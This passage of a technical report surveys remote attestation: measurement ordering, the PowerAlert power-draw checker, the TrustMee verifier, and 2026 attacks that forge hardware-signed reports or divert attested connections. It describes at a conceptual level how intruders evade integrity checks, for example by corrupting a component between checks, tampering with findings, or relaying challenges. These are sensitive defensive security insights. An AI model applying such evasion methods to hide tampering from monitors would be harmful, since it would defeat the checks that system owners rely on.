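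The order of the checks and the virus scan also matters. In Rowe's example, one component checks the scanner and another checks the kernel, and the hardware measures both components at startup. If both checks come before the scan, an intruder who wants to corrupt the scanner unnoticed must do so in the short interval between the scanner's check and the scan. If the scanner is checked after the scan, the intruder can corrupt it weeks earlier, make it report a clean machine, and repair it just before it is checked.

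Rowe proved a general version of this. If a system measures its deeper components first, an intruder can escape detection only by very recently corrupting something the measurement depends on, or by corrupting something deeper still. The verifier also needs proof of the order in which the measurements were taken. A signed set of TPM registers does not always provide that proof, so Rowe proposes a way of combining the measurements that preserves it.

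Checking the kernel gives less assurance about a learned detector than about a scanner, because the learned detector judges records that the kernel produced over hours or days. A check just before reading the verdict does not show that the kernel was intact when it produced those records. Checks before and after that period give more assurance, but an intruder could alter the kernel after one check and restore it before the next. Repeated checks would still help with protected logs such as those of Custos and Nitro, which don't show when a takeover happened. If the kernel passes at noon and fails at 12:10, the records from before noon deserve more trust than the later ones.

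The results also have to reach the verifier unaltered. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) describes a trusted kernel component that correctly detects that the virus checker is corrupt. The finding passes through the virus checker on its way to the verifier, and the intruder changes it to a clean result. The component can prevent this by signing the finding before passing it on.

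### Checking a computer by its power use

*POWERALERT* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) describes a check that doesn't rely on any trusted component inside the machine. A small external box measures the electric current flowing to the processor.

At random times, the box sends the machine a newly generated program and a random number. The program hashes a random selection of the kernel's fixed memory and returns the result, which the box compares with the result for a clean kernel. An intruder could make the program read a clean copy of the kernel instead. But redirecting the reads adds at least four instructions to each pass through the program's loop, so the processor's current stays at its hashing level for longer than it should.

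The box learns in advance what an untampered run looks like. On the test machine, the processor drew 0.87 amperes when idle, 2.34 while loading the program and 1.58 while hashing. A regression model predicted the hashing time with a mean error of about 5.5 microseconds. PowerAlert is therefore a learned detector too, but the intruder's software can't falsify its sensor readings.

It assumes that the machine is clean while the box learns. The intruder may control all the software but not change the hardware, the firmware or the processor's speed. The box must know the kernel's normal state completely, and nobody may interfere with its connection to the machine.

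Each check takes about 0.9 milliseconds, during which the machine runs nothing else. At the sampling rate used in the simulations, a check reads 2,331 bytes of a kernel that occupies about 200 megabytes, so it has about a one in 90,000 chance of reading a particular altered byte. With a check every minute, an intruder who changed one byte and never hid the change would have about a 15% chance of being caught within ten days. If the intruder had altered 100 scattered bytes, detection would take about 15 hours on average, and a ransomware gang that needed only an hour would escape 94% of the time.

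Fawaz and colleagues designed PowerAlert for patient intruders, who may stay for months. They simulated ten days in which an intruder regularly restored the kernel to avoid the checks. To stay hidden, the intruder might have to suspend malicious activity as much as 70% of the time, and intruders who were active for longer ran a higher risk of detection. The researchers did not test PowerAlert against real rootkits. It checks only memory that should never change, so it would miss a process that an intruder had removed from the kernel's process list.

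### Attestation in 2026

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor's security hardware takes over the TPM's role of signing the evidence. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), each AMD chip derives its signing key from the firmware version and from secrets that AMD fuses into the chip during manufacturing. AMD certifies this key through a certificate chain that ends at its own master key. Intel's version likewise relies on Intel's certificates and on small protected programs that Intel signs, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider's software, but does have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

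Every platform has its own evidence format, so verifiers need separate code for each. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has 11 such modules. These modules process data that an attacker may have written, and a flaw in one could compromise the checks for every platform.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evidence should identify the code needed to check it. The verifier runs this code in a sandbox that limits its computing time and network access. An attacker could supply checking code that approves everything, so the verifier also records the code's hash and any signer. The company's policy then accepts only code that the company has approved.

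Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested TrustMee with evidence from three types of hardware. Once the checking code was in memory, TrustMee was 3.3% faster than Trustee's original method for Intel's confidential virtual machines and 6.7% faster for Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs. For AMD's confidential virtual machines, it took 3.67 times as long. Letting the verifier's own software do the cryptography reduced this to 1.47 times, which was less than 3 milliseconds longer than Trustee's method.

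TrustMee can also check software settings. One of its modules examines the rules that control which programs a confidential machine may run. It compares the hash of the fixed part of the rules with an approved list, then extracts the settings that vary between customers so that they can be checked against a policy. A similar module could hash a learned detector's code and model and report the threshold as a number. The company could then accept any threshold between 4 and 6 without registering a new hash after each adjustment.

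Another module checks control-flow evidence and identifies the jump that broke the rules, which supplies part of what Ammar and colleagues found missing. But the researchers have not yet connected that evidence to a hardware root of trust. TrustMee also can't detect mistakes in approved checking code.

### When the hardware signs a false report

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the hardware never signs a false report. Researchers showed several times in 2026 that it can.

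In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack that could extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the attack allows forged reports for any firmware version, so a verifier gains no protection on the affected chips by requiring the latest version. The flaw now has a patch, but a patch can't replace a secret that an attacker has already copied, because the secret is part of the chip.

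In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor can prevent some of AMD's memory protections from starting properly, which lets it read and change a guest's memory or forge valid reports. The same month, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a small device that drops some writes to a server's memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. This works because the encryption keeps data secret but does not show how recent they are. The researchers used the device to forge reports from Intel's confidential virtual machines. An attacker needs physical access to the server, but can install the device within minutes.

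Ordinary TPMs have also had flaws. *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (TechSpot, 2026) reported in August that fixes had been available since May.

How much these failures matter depends on what the intruder controls. An intruder who controls only the guest's operating system can't use Mior or DDRop, which require control of the hypervisor or physical access to the server, so attestation can still expose their changes to the detector. Attestation is much less useful against a dishonest cloud provider, or an intruder who has stolen the account that manages a company's hypervisors.

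A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. A compromised web server could forward the verifier's challenge to a clean server and return the clean server's valid reply. PowerAlert would detect the extra network traffic by measuring the current the processor draws. A company that uses ordinary attestation can record each machine's key when it installs the machine, and reject replies signed with any other key.

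Recording keys does not solve the problem when a host sends its records to a detector in the cloud. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert an attested connection so that the client verifies a genuine server but sends its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A host could therefore check that the right detector is running and still send its records to an attacker. *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding evidence about the data centre where the machine runs, which would help to show where a reply came from.
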